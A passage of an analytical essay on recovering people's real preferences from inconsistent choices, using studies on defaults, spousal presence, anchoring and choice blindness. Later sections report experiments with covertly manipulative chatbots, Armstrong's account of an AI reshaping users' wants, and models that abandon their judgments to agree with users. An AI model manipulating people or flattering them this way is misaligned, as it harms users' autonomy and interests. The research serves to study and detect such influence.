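- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 50% of employees enrol in a pension when they have to opt in, and 90% when they have to opt out. People who opt in have gone against the default, so by the fourth assumption they would also enrol if enrolment were the default. That makes 50% of employees consistent enrollers. By the same reasoning, the 10% who opt out are consistent refusers. Together they are 60% of the workforce, and 50/60, or 83%, of these consistent choosers want to enrol. In general, if a share A enrols under opt-in and a share B under opt-out, the estimated share of consistent choosers who want to enrol is A / (A + 1 − B).

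The other 40% accept whatever the default is, and what they want is unknown. The share of the whole workforce that wants a pension is therefore between 50%, if none of them wants one, and 90%, if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after it. So 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. Their estimates for everyone else depend on what they assume about the people who flip:

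| Assumption about employees who flip | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They flip because the decision matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 56.1% | 69.2% |

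The second row is probably wrong. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent ones were also much keener to enrol. The choice between the last two rows depends on why people change their choice with the frame, which we can't tell from enrolment figures.

Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing the gap by varying something that affects how easily the default sways people but not what they want, such as the amount of paperwork. In the invented workforce, suppose a shorter form brings enrolment to 55% under opt-in and 75% under opt-out. Consistent enrollers rise from 50% to 55% of employees, and consistent refusers from 10% to 25%. Of the 20% of employees who no longer follow the default, a quarter want to enrol, compared with 83% of those who already chose consistently with the longer form.

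The fourth assumption is doubtful when the frames differ in wording. Without it, up to 10% of the invented workforce might enrol only when enrolment isn't the default, and 83% becomes a minimum. An option that 30% choose under one frame and 40% under the other could even be the one that 70% prefer, if the two groups don't overlap and everyone in them wants it. In Wyszynski and Diederich's online experiment, where many flips went against the wording, the formula would put the share of consistent choices that favoured the gamble at 39%, when the true figure was about 35%. The assumption is probably safer for defaults, and every group of employees at the firm enrolled more under opt-out.

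An influencer can break the second assumption by deciding who sees which frame. If the bank sends the letter about nine good years mainly to customers who already like funds, comparing the two groups no longer measures the letter's effect. The nephew does something similar when he picks the evening after the funeral.

### Highlighting as added value

A website can highlight several options at once. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) gives each option x two numbers, u(x) and v(x), where v(x) is never negative. The option is worth u(x) to a person when nothing draws attention to it, and u(x) + v(x) when something does, such as a green button or a bestseller banner. The person picks whichever option is worth most at that moment. Someone who chooses this way can flip all the time, so Ruth's flips don't refute the model.

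Some flips do refute it. Suppose Ruth picks the deposit while the fund's button is green. She has rejected the fund even with its extra value, so she should also reject it without that value. If she then picks the fund when both buttons are grey, no values of u and v can explain her choices. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that the only requirement is that removing the highlight from an option the person didn't choose leaves the choice unchanged. With two options there are 16 patterns of choice, and six of them meet this requirement. In two of the six, the person always picks the same option, and in the other four they pick the highlighted option whenever only one is highlighted.

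For a population, the model assumes that each person has their own u and v, and the test uses market shares. Suppose 70% of customers choose product a when nothing is highlighted, 45% when only b or only c is highlighted, and 10% when both are. These shares are inconsistent with the model. Highlighting b or c alone draws 25% of customers away from a. Anyone who leaves a when both are highlighted must prefer highlighted b or highlighted c to a, so they would also have left when only that product was highlighted. Highlighting both can therefore draw away at most 50% of customers, so at least 20% should still choose a.

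When the shares do fit, they may not determine the mix of people behind them. In another of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70% choose a when only a is highlighted, 10% when only b is, 40% when both are and 60% when neither is. Exactly 10% of people always choose a and 30% always choose b. The remaining 60% follow a lone highlight, but the share of people who do this and choose a in the other two cases could be anything from 20% to 30%.

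The model also doesn't specify what the extra value is. Ruth's nephew's recommendation could make the fund more valuable to her because she has good reason to trust his judgment, or because he makes her feel guilty. Her choices could fit the model perfectly in either case.

### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have a preference independent of the frames that could be recovered. They object to the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. They argue that this practice treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its supporters don't explain how that agent reasons.

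Removing the influence of a frame doesn't settle what to choose. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't make an apple the right choice.

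Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy companies sell the same product on complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have made a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. Ruth's choice between two funds that differ only in their fees is similar, but her choice between the fund and the deposit is more like the mug case.

Bernheim largely agrees about the inner agent. Like Zaller, he thinks people put a preference together only when they have to choose or answer a question. The rule of unambiguous choice doesn't need an inner agent, because it allows the mug to be worth anything between the two prices. Someone still has to decide which choices were mistakes, but Bernheim counts only misunderstandings of fact, which an observer can often check.

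The objection is more serious for estimates of what inconsistent people want. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks such people have no preferences worth counting can consider only the consistent choosers. On that view, the 77.7% still holds, but the last three rows of their table are meaningless. Even if Ruth had no settled preference, her assistant would still have to do something. Sunstein and Thaler make this point about a cafeteria, where the manager has to put some food at the front of the counter even if customers will take whatever is there.

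### Who the flippers and the consistent choosers are

In the workforce where 50% enrol under one default and 90% under the other, the 40% who switch may be delaying the paperwork or have no view about pensions. They may take the default as advice, which would break the first assumption, or a manager may have pressured them not to fill in the form. The enrolment figures are the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A shorter form would help people who are putting off the paperwork but do little for someone under pressure from a manager.

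The method treats consistent choosers' choices as what they want, so it can miss manipulation that makes people choose consistently. Suppose that 35% of employees originally enrolled in a pension under opt-in and 85% under opt-out, so that half the workforce followed the default and 70% of the consistent choosers enrolled. A salesman on commission then frightens 15 employees in every 100 into enrolling whatever the default is. Ten of them used to follow the default and five used to refuse. Enrolment rises to 50% under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, the estimated share who want to enrol rises from 70% to 83%, and the share who follow the default falls from 50% to 40%. An analyst with only the later figures would mistake the salesman's effect for a stronger preference for pensions and would underestimate how many employees the default originally swayed.

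Bernheim defends trusting consistent choices with the example of a man who never orders salad. An economist could claim that the man really prefers salad but habit always stops him. If no setting would ever lead him to order one, though, Bernheim suspects that the preference is contrived. This is a sensible reply to most of the odd explanations that fit Ruth's behaviour. But by the same reasoning, we would fail to detect manipulation by a nephew who had won her over completely, because none of her choices would then conflict.

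## Choices that change with who is present

Ruth accepts the fund when her nephew is with her but declines it on evenings when he stays at home. A flip like this, which depends on who is watching or taking part in the choice, is a presence effect. Of all her flips, this one most directly suggests another person's influence. Before treating the choices she makes alone as her real preferences, the assistant would need to know how much company changes the choices of people whom nobody is manipulating.

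### Vouchers for wives, or for couples

In *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility*, Ashraf, Field and Lee (2014) offered 749 married women in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, a voucher for free contraceptives and a prompt appointment with a nurse. The clinic normally had long queues and often ran out of injectable contraceptives, which many women wanted because a husband can't easily detect them. About half of the women, chosen at random, received the voucher in private, and only the wife had to sign it. For the others, the researchers handed the voucher to the husband in front of his wife, and both had to sign.

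Of the women who received the voucher alone, 53% used it, and 43% of those whose husbands were involved did. The gap was wider (63% against 47%) among women who wanted no child for at least two years and believed that their husbands wanted more children than they did. Among the other women, the gap was about 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Those percentages alone don't show why the husbands made a difference, since some couples might have talked it over and agreed to have another child. Ashraf and colleagues also interviewed the women about what they had done with the voucher. Of those who had received it alone and used it, 11% said they had done so secretly because their husband would have refused, and another 5% seem to have misled him about what the voucher was for. These women account for between 60% and 85% of the gap.

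The Zambian experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the husband's presence, because he also had a veto. A woman whose husband refused to sign had lost an option, so leaving her voucher unused wasn't strictly a change of choice. Ruth's nephew, by contrast, has no veto over her savings. The husbands' power was also fairly open. A wife who leaves a voucher unused because her husband said no has been controlled, perhaps coerced, but nobody has bypassed her judgment.

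### A day's wage, in three settings

An earlier experiment kept the options the same for everyone. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, invited 146 married couples to a bank in the southern Philippines and gave each spouse 200 pesos, about a day's wage. They could deposit the money in their own account, their spouse's account or a joint one, or take it as a gift certificate for clothes. Only the person named on the certificate could use it, and it expired within two weeks.

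Ashraf assigned the couples at random to three settings. In the private setting, spouses sat in separate rooms and didn't know whether the other had received any money. A random draw sometimes replaced a person's choice, so anyone whose spouse found out later could blame bad luck. In the public setting, spouses sat in the same room, knew each other's options, and chose without talking, aware that they would compare choices afterwards. In the third setting, they had to discuss each decision before making it.

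| | Men, private | Men, public | Men, after discussion | Women, private | Women, public | Women, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes for themselves | 25% | 58% | 30% | 38% | 40% | 28% |
| Own account | 52% | 23% | 32% | 54% | 35% | 52% |
| Spouse's or joint account | 23% | 19% | 38% | 8% | 25% | 20% |

The men's choices changed most. In about 80% of these families the wife did the budgeting, and husbands are expected by custom to hand over their earnings. Ashraf argues that a man can keep money from a wife who doesn't know about it. If she is going to find out, she can claim whatever is in his account, but she can't easily claim a shirt he has already bought. Once she has told him what she wants, ignoring her becomes open defiance, and more men put the money in her account.

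The pattern depended more on who controlled the savings than on sex. Men whose wives made the savings decisions were 65 percentage points more likely to choose the clothes in public than in private. For women whose husbands made those decisions, the difference was 60 points.

A man who wanted a little money of his own could have made all three choices without changing his mind about anything. Only the consequences at home differed. And this happened in ordinary marriages. If the groups of men were alike, at least 33% of them would choose differently in public than in private. Suppose, as before, that the assistant starts with a 5% chance that someone is manipulating Ruth. Even if every manipulated person flipped in the manipulator's company, one flip would raise that chance only to about 14%. (The 33% comes from fewer than 100 men, and a nephew is not a spouse, so the calculation is rough.)

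The direction of the flip is more informative. When wives merely watched, their husbands shifted towards spending the money on themselves, which presumably wasn't what the wives wanted. Ruth's choices flip in favour of her nephew's commission every time. But the husbands' choices also shifted in their wives' favour after a discussion, and the likeliest explanation there is a custom that most of the men accepted.

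### Answers that nobody can trace

People also worry about audiences other than their spouses. A Russian asked by a pollster about Vladimir Putin may wonder who else will see the answer. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing whom they support. Half of the respondents see a short list of names and say how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with Putin added. If the first group supports 1.2 names on average and the second 2.0 (invented figures), the difference of 0.8 means that about 80% of people support Putin.

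Their estimate for early 2015 was about 80%, within 10 points of what people told pollsters directly. Columbia SIPA, the public affairs school where Frye presented the work, reported a gap of 6 to 7 points in one survey and 8 to 9 in another. This gap could be the share of people who were afraid to tell the truth.

The gap could also come from the method. The researchers ran the same kind of experiment with foreign leaders, adding Fidel Castro to a list of Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela. Russians had no reason to hide their opinion of Castro, yet his estimated support from the list was nine points below the 60% who expressed it directly, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Between late 2020 and mid-2022 the gap for Putin was larger. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found that Putin's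 support was 10 to 20 points lower than in the polls if the list results were taken at face value, but their placebo lists again pointed to a downward bias in the method.

A difference between private and public answers can't all be attributed to concealment, because arranging the privacy can also change the answers. When Ruth chooses alone, for example, her nephew isn't there, but neither is anyone who could explain the form.

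A list experiment can't be used on Ruth, because it only gives an estimate for a group, but it could help her assistant. The bank could ask its older customers how many of several things happened to them in the past year, and add "a relative pressed me to sign something" to the list for half of them. That would replace the guess of 5% with an estimate, though probably a somewhat low one.

### Why company changes a choice

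Ruth might sign beside her nephew out of fear, if she thinks he will stop driving her to the hospital. More than half of the Zambian women said that their husbands had at some point threatened them with violence, so fear may have affected their choices too. Ruth might also sign out of politeness, because refusing a relative across the kitchen table is awkward, and plan to ring the bank in the morning and cancel. Or she may want him to think she is a sensible aunt. In all these cases, she thinks no better of the fund than she did before he arrived.

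Information he shares, such as an explanation of a clause, would give her a reason to change her view of the fund. And if she cares that he is short of money, helping him is something she herself wants.

Ruth's refusal when alone fits fear, politeness or a wish for approval somewhat better than it fits new information or concern for her nephew. If she had learned something about the fund during his visit, she would still know it the next evening, and if she wanted to help him, she could do it by post. But she may forget the explanation, or think of his need only when he is in the room.

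Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, separated some of these causes by measuring people's tastes before anyone could influence them. In their online experiment, 174 University of Konstanz students chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to knowledge questions. They made 50 decisions of each kind alone, then 10 more after seeing what five other students had picked.

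Since students might simply have repeated an earlier answer, the researchers predicted each choice between A and B from the student's earlier comparisons of both with two other options, C and D. Someone who preferred B to C and C to A would presumably prefer B to A. They then fitted a model in which

P(option) is proportional to e^(λ × own liking) × (expected share of others choosing it)^f

Here λ measures how much a student's own taste counts, and f measures how strongly they follow other people. At f = 0 they ignore others, and above 1 they follow a majority more than proportionally. The average f was 1.22 for paintings and 2.61 for questions. By these figures, a student with no leaning either way who expects 80% of others to choose an option would choose it about 84% of the time for paintings and 97% of the time for questions.

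In some sessions, an outsider looked at six students' choices and picked one student to gain €10. In others, the student picked lost €10. When the choices were about paintings, students followed the others less if they could win money, since standing out might pay, and more if they could lose it. Neither arrangement made any difference with knowledge questions. This is probably because other people's choices serve mainly as evidence when a question has a right answer, while the wish to please or avoid trouble can have more influence in matters of taste.

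Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues prompted some Russians to think of Putin's ratings as low, and support for Putin fell. Support also fell in a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer, suggesting that some of them had sincerely changed their minds.

Neither experiment closely matches the nephew's case. The decision to buy the fund depends partly on fact and partly on taste, and the strangers whose choices the students saw earned no commission.

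### When people care what an observer learns

The model of an overridden person allowed for a strange planner that signs whatever Ruth wants. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, reach a similar impasse with a perfectly rational person. In their example, Alice chooses among political blogs and knows that somebody is tracking her. She may avoid her favorite because she doesn't want the tracker to know she likes it.

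They describe Alice's wants as a ranking of pairs (x, B), where x is the thing she chooses (here, a blog) and B is what the observer learns about her preferences from the choice. They then make the reasonable assumptions that for any given x, she prefers the observer to learn less, and that her ranking of the blogs is the same for every B. Even so, they prove that every possible set of choices is compatible with every possible ranking of the blogs.

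Ruth's case shows why the assumptions don't help. If she chooses the deposit in front of her nephew, he learns that she prefers it to the fund, and if she chooses the fund, he learns the opposite. Each choice reveals something the other doesn't, so her wish to reveal less doesn't favour either. Her stable ranking of the products would settle her choice only if he learned the same thing either way, which he never does. If she signs for the fund, she may therefore want it, or she may want the deposit but be unable to bear him knowing that she distrusts his advice. This remains true if she suspects that he knows she is managing his impression of her, and Cummings and colleagues prove the same result for any depth of such second-guessing.

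The theorem also applies to the assistant, which is an observer too. On her evenings alone, Ruth may decline the fund because she doesn't want the bank's software to record her as reckless. Cummings and colleagues note that this gives companies and intelligence agencies a reason to conceal that they are watching. An assistant that concealed this might get more accurate data, but Ruth would have good reason never to trust it again.

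Stronger assumptions make the theory testable. In their additive model, an option is worth u(x) minus a penalty v(x, y) for each rejected option y, because the observer learns that the chooser ranks x above y. Suppose Ruth values the deposit at 5 and the fund at 4. If her nephew is watching, choosing the deposit over the fund carries a penalty of 3, and choosing the fund over the deposit carries none. She keeps the deposit when she is alone, but signs for the fund when he is present because the deposit is then worth only 2 to her.

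This model can also explain any choices between only two products, but with four products it can fail. Suppose that adding a government bond to the choice makes Ruth switch from the fund to the deposit. She must then mind being seen to prefer the fund to the bond more than she minds being seen to prefer the deposit to it. Suppose adding the bond also makes her switch from gold to the fund, and from the deposit to gold. She would then have to mind the fund more than the deposit, gold more than the fund, and the deposit more than gold, which is impossible. Those six choices, from three pairs with and without the bond, would refute the model. Ruth has never faced such a set of choices, and few people do.

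### Detecting influence between two people

Cuhadaroglu (2017), in *Choosing on influence*, models two people and uses the choices of both. Each person has consistent preferences but may not rank every pair of options. They first discard any option they rank below another available one. If more than one remains, they use the other person's preferences to narrow the choice.

Suppose Ruth ranks the deposit above gold, her nephew ranks the fund above the deposit, and neither has any other preferences. Offered all three, she rules out gold, can't decide between the fund and the deposit, and follows him in choosing the fund. Without the deposit, which she had turned down anyway, she would accept either gold or the fund, because neither she nor her nephew ranks one above the other. This change reveals his influence. If she herself had ranked the fund above the deposit and the deposit above gold,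 she would also have ranked the fund above gold, and removing the deposit would have changed nothing. The nephew's own choices show no such inconsistency about the fund and the deposit, so in the model that ranking is his.

Cuhadaroglu proves that two people's choices fit this model exactly when they meet three conditions:

- An option that someone would choose from each of two menus is also one they would choose from the two menus combined.
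- Once a person has made their final selection, the other person's choices could not narrow it further.
- If either person picks a over b, then for at least one of the two, removing b from any menu that contains a changes nothing.

The last condition is the most important, because it means that one person's inconsistency must match a consistent preference in the other. When the conditions hold, an observer can recover most of what each person wants and who influenced whom. The exceptions are pairs of options where both people consistently make the same choice. If they agree about everything, they may have the same tastes, or one may have no views and copy the other.

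This is a rare case in which inconsistent choices identify an influencer, but the influence is mild. The other person only fills gaps in the chooser's own ranking and gains nothing by it, so they are more like a trusted friend than a salesperson on commission. The model would not cover a nephew who pushed Ruth into reversing a ranking of her own.

Choices that fit a pattern of influence don't prove that the two people have influenced each other, either. Cuhadaroglu describes one shopper who shortlists the healthiest products and then takes the cheapest, and another who does the reverse. Each would seem to be influencing the other. Cuhadaroglu suggests comparing choices from before and after the two people met, or in different company.

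A nephew can also influence Ruth's choice just by mentioning the fund. In *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences*, Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao (2019) split the chance of choosing an option into the chance of noticing it and the chance of choosing it once noticed. A peer who affects only attention makes people more likely to notice whatever the peer has picked, while a peer who affects preferences changes how people choose among the options they have noticed. An observer can tell the two apart with a long enough record of everybody's choices. Kashaev and colleagues applied the method to two Chinese tea chains, which often decide where to open stores. Ruth will probably move her life savings only once, so she won't leave a long enough record.

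### Is the private choice the genuine one?

The Zambian experiment offers the best support for trusting private choices. Women who secretly used their vouchers told interviewers why, and the effect was largest among those who had already said they didn't want a child soon. The theory of privacy-aware choice also supports trusting them, since Alice would pick her favourite blog if her choice didn't affect what anyone learned.

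People who choose in private can still be influenced by someone who isn't there. The Filipino men who put money in their own accounts in private were, on Ashraf's account, hiding it from their wives. Fershtman and Segal (2018), in *Preferences and Social Influence*, distinguish people's unchanging core preferences from the socially influenced ones they act on, but this doesn't imply that people act on their core preferences when they are alone. Influence can also last because it changes what a person prefers. *Behavioural Influence*, a paper on how people's choices affect one another, cites a finding that one roommate's drinking affects the other's mainly in this way. Likewise, Ruth may decline the fund when she is alone because of her late husband's opinions.

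Some people also want company because they don't trust themselves alone. When Ashraf asked men why their wives held the family's money, most answered that otherwise they would spend it. One explained, "I'm very impulsive when it comes to spending my money." Such a man has decided in advance that he makes better choices with his wife involved. Ruth may similarly ask her nephew over because she puts off every financial decision when she is alone.

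Acting on a private choice can have drawbacks too. Two years after the Zambian experiment, Ashraf and colleagues asked the women who had wanted to wait, and whose husbands wanted more children, to compare their health with that of other women. Of those who had received the voucher with their husbands, 73% said their health was good or excellent, compared with 51% of those who had received it alone. The women who had received it alone also seemed less happy, although they were no more likely to have separated or to report violence. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that secrecy led to mistrust. These women may have wanted both contraception and a peaceful marriage, and the private voucher helped them only with contraception.

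Lawyers who draw up wills for elderly clients often ask the relatives to wait outside, and doctors try to see a patient alone before asking about violence at home. A frightened person can't safely answer in front of the person they fear, and a polite one may not want to contradict a relative who is in the room. The lawyer also wants evidence in case someone later contests the will. Neither professional has to assume that the private answer is the true one, since they can ask for reasons, invite the relative back in, and ask again if the answer changes. This works partly because the conversation is confidential, so the client can speak without the relatives finding out. Ruth's assistant could offer her the same kind of conversation, but only if she believes it won't tell her nephew or the bank what she says.

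## Manipulation that leaves choices consistent

Suppose the assistant offers Ruth a confidential conversation, she trusts it, and she says she wants the fund. She says the same after reading either letter, whether or not her nephew has visited. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, her choices now rank the fund above the deposit. By the earlier arithmetic, each pair of matching answers is also slight evidence that no one has manipulated her.

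That arithmetic assumed that manipulated people change their answers more often than others. But an influencer may need to change a person's answer only once if the person then sticks to it.

### Orderly prices around a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including chocolates, two kinds of wine and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy one of the products on these terms. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16. Armstrong's random number that changes the price of chocolate is a simplified version of this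 effect.

Each student's prices still made sense relative to one another. More than 95% of students priced the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The average price of the keyboard was about 1.9 times that of the trackball among students with the lowest digits and 2.1 times among those with the highest. An observer who compared only each student's own prices would have had little reason to suspect manipulation.

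Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one, so at $25 she could accept or refuse either. If she happens to accept the ordinary wine at $25, she must then value the better one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her first answer limits her later ones in the same way. Someone who remembered all their past choices and kept new ones in line with them would always be consistent, but this would show only that they had a good memory.

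In another experiment, 132 students listened to a 30-second high-pitched tone. The computer asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and did not ask the rest either question. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each price, the computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and told them to reconsider if their answers didn't fit the price. Students who had started with the 50-cent question still asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had started with 10. Both groups wanted more money for longer tones, and their prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

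Bidding in a market did not remove the effect either. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, after asking each group about a payment of either 10 cents or $1. Bids within the groups converged, but the average bid for a 60-second tone was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. Wei Dai objected to looking for contradictions between people because they might all go wrong in the same direction. This happened on a small scale within these groups, and a student who compared their bid with the others' would have seen nothing unusual.

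The order of the numbers also matters. In one experiment, students heard three different sounds, each with a different starting price. Those who began with 90 cents and ended with 10 asked for 63 cents to listen to the last sound, while those given the same prices in the opposite order asked for 45. If Ruth's nephew was the first to suggest what return would make up for the risk of a loss, his figure may still affect her after she has heard the bank's.

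These effects were fairly narrow. The starting price didn't change how students ranked the tone against other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and it made no clear difference to whether they would rather hear the tone or have a finger squeezed in a vice. Similarly, a suggested figure might change the interest rate at which Ruth would give up her deposit without changing how much she dislikes losing money. But Ariely and colleagues report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people who have sampled an experience sometimes don't even know whether it is good or bad.

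Researchers dispute how strong the effect is. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the tone and found an effect about half as large, which could have been due to chance. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the repetition was too imprecise to contradict the original, partly because nearly half of its prices were 10 cents or less and had little room to fall. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with students every year, and reported that it had worked. Such independent results matter because the three have since disputed the data in a different study that Ariely co-wrote. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none for some kinds of number, including random ones, so an influencer would probably do better to suggest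 a figure that sounds reasonable.

### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*), and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. When the researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

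The swaps can also change people's later choices. Wu cites a study in which people's later choices of faces followed the swapped ones, and another in which reversed answers to a political survey shifted how people intended to vote. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers on political issues, then asked the same questions again later in the session and a week afterwards. Both times, the answers had moved towards the reversed position. The change was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for that position.

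An observer with a complete record of one of these people's answers would see a single change of mind, but one who arrived after the swap would see someone who gave much the same answer each time and could defend it.

Wu had 50 people compare AI replies, the kind of work that produces training data for chatbots. Each person read 20 pairs and picked the better reply in each. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected reply, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One person had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

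That person was not typical, since only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% described the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the person hadn't objected to the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either reply. So most people missed the swap, or let it pass, without clearly taking on the new preference. In a questionnaire at the end, some people who had never objected described what had happened, and research on pupil size suggests that people may notice some swaps without saying so. Wu did not measure later choices, so the experiment can't show whether the swaps changed anyone's preferences.

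Ruth would be much more likely to notice if someone swapped her decision about her savings than if they swapped her opinion of a chatbot's reply. Still, her nephew could fill in the form, remark that she had seemed keen on the fund last week, and ask what she had liked about it. She would answer in her own words, and arguing for the fund might make her keener on it. If a lawyer or an assistant later asked for her reasons, she would give good ones.

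Wu also tested how such errors affect an AI that learns from people's choices, by training reward models on human ratings after randomly swapping some of them. The usual check is how often the model picks the answer people preferred. Swapping 10% of the ratings lowered this score by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But swapping about a sixth of the ratings was enough to halve the average margin by which a small model favoured the better answer, and swapping about a third did the same for a larger model. A developer who looked only at the usual score would miss most of this damage.

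### What experiments on covert AI influence have measured

The influencer could also be a chatbot. Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral AI or one with a hidden instruction to steer them towards harmful options. On the financial decisions, 62% of people moved towards a harmful option after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 36% after talking to the neutral one. On the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Moving towards a harmful option was therefore only about 1.7 times as common with manipulation as without it for financial decisions, and about 3.3 times as common for emotional ones. Giving the manipulative AI a set of psychological tactics to use made little difference.

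Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) tested whether warnings protect people from a manipulative chatbot. Their 488 participants each picked a topic they were unsure about, such as managing money, and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim. About half saw notices that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and its aim. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the claim the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points without the notices and 3.3 points with them.

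Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so a person's growing certainty did not show whether the chatbot had moved them. The size of a person's shift was also weak evidence, because shifts varied widely within each group. If the shifts followed a bell curve, someone who moved 15 points was about equally likely to come from either group.

The notices drew on the chatbot's record of the tactics it was using, because Smith and colleagues had found no reliable way to recognise tactics from the text. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. An assistant with a transcript of everything the nephew said might be no better at recognising his tactics.

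Both experiments report a shift in people's views but don't measure whether those views were consistent. Smith and colleagues took one rating before the conversation and one straight after it, and Sabour and colleagues also compared people's preferences before and after. These results don't show whether the people whose views shifted would have kept their new opinion under a different wording, or dropped it after hearing the next persuasive speaker.

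### Fanatics and yes-men

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong calls these two outcomes the engineered fanatic, who firmly holds the values an AI planted, and the yes-man, who agrees to anything the AI suggests.

He arrives at them while looking for a way to detect an AI that changes people's wants to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose the assistant scores 10 if it persuades Ruth to want growth and then provides it, and 8 if it does the same with safety. It would score highest by talking her into wanting growth. But the units are arbitrary. If its programmers had measured safety in units half the size, the 8 would be 16, and the assistant would score highest by talking her into wanting safety. An assistant that couldn't influence her wants would act the same way in both cases, because doubling a score doesn't change which action scores highest. So if Ruth's final wants depend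 on the units, the assistant has probably been shaping them.

This test can catch an AI that makes fanatics. Armstrong concedes that it fails for yes-men, because a yes-man would be useful to an AI under almost any scoring.

Counting flips, which Armstrong doesn't discuss in the post, should have the opposite strengths. If Ruth were a yes-man, she would sign for the fund when her nephew recommended it and switch back to the deposit when a bank clerk recommended it. If she were a fanatic, she would choose the fund every time. Even a yes-man would look consistent if only one person advised her about money.

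Some language models change their choices to agree with the user. Wu asked 13 models which of two replies was better, then told them that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Most of the models had reliably corrected Wu when calmly told that they had chosen the other reply, so they could tell what they had chosen but gave it up anyway.

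The calculation changes if manipulated people are a mixture of fanatics and yes-men. Earlier, a manipulated person flipped on 40% of pairs. Suppose instead that half are fanatics who flip on 5% of pairs and half are yes-men who flip on 75%. The average is still 40%. As before, the assistant starts with a 5% chance that Ruth is manipulated and assumes that she would flip on 25% of pairs if she isn't.

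| Flips in ten pairs | Chance if manipulated | Chance if not | Probability of manipulation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.299 | 0.056 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.146 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.141 | 0.0004 | 95% |

When all manipulated people were assumed to flip 40% of the time, four flips in ten raised the probability of manipulation to about 8%. With two types, four flips almost rule it out, because neither a fanatic nor a yes-man is likely to flip four times in ten. A record with no flips is now mildly suspicious, but less so if the assistant doesn't know how often Ruth normally flips, since some people hardly ever do. If her ordinary rate is equally likely to be 10%, 25% or 40%, a record with no flips raises the probability of manipulation only to about 10%. All of these rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how manipulated people divide between the two types. Without some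 such figure, the assistant can't tell whether a steady record is evidence against manipulation.

### A coherent person with someone else's values

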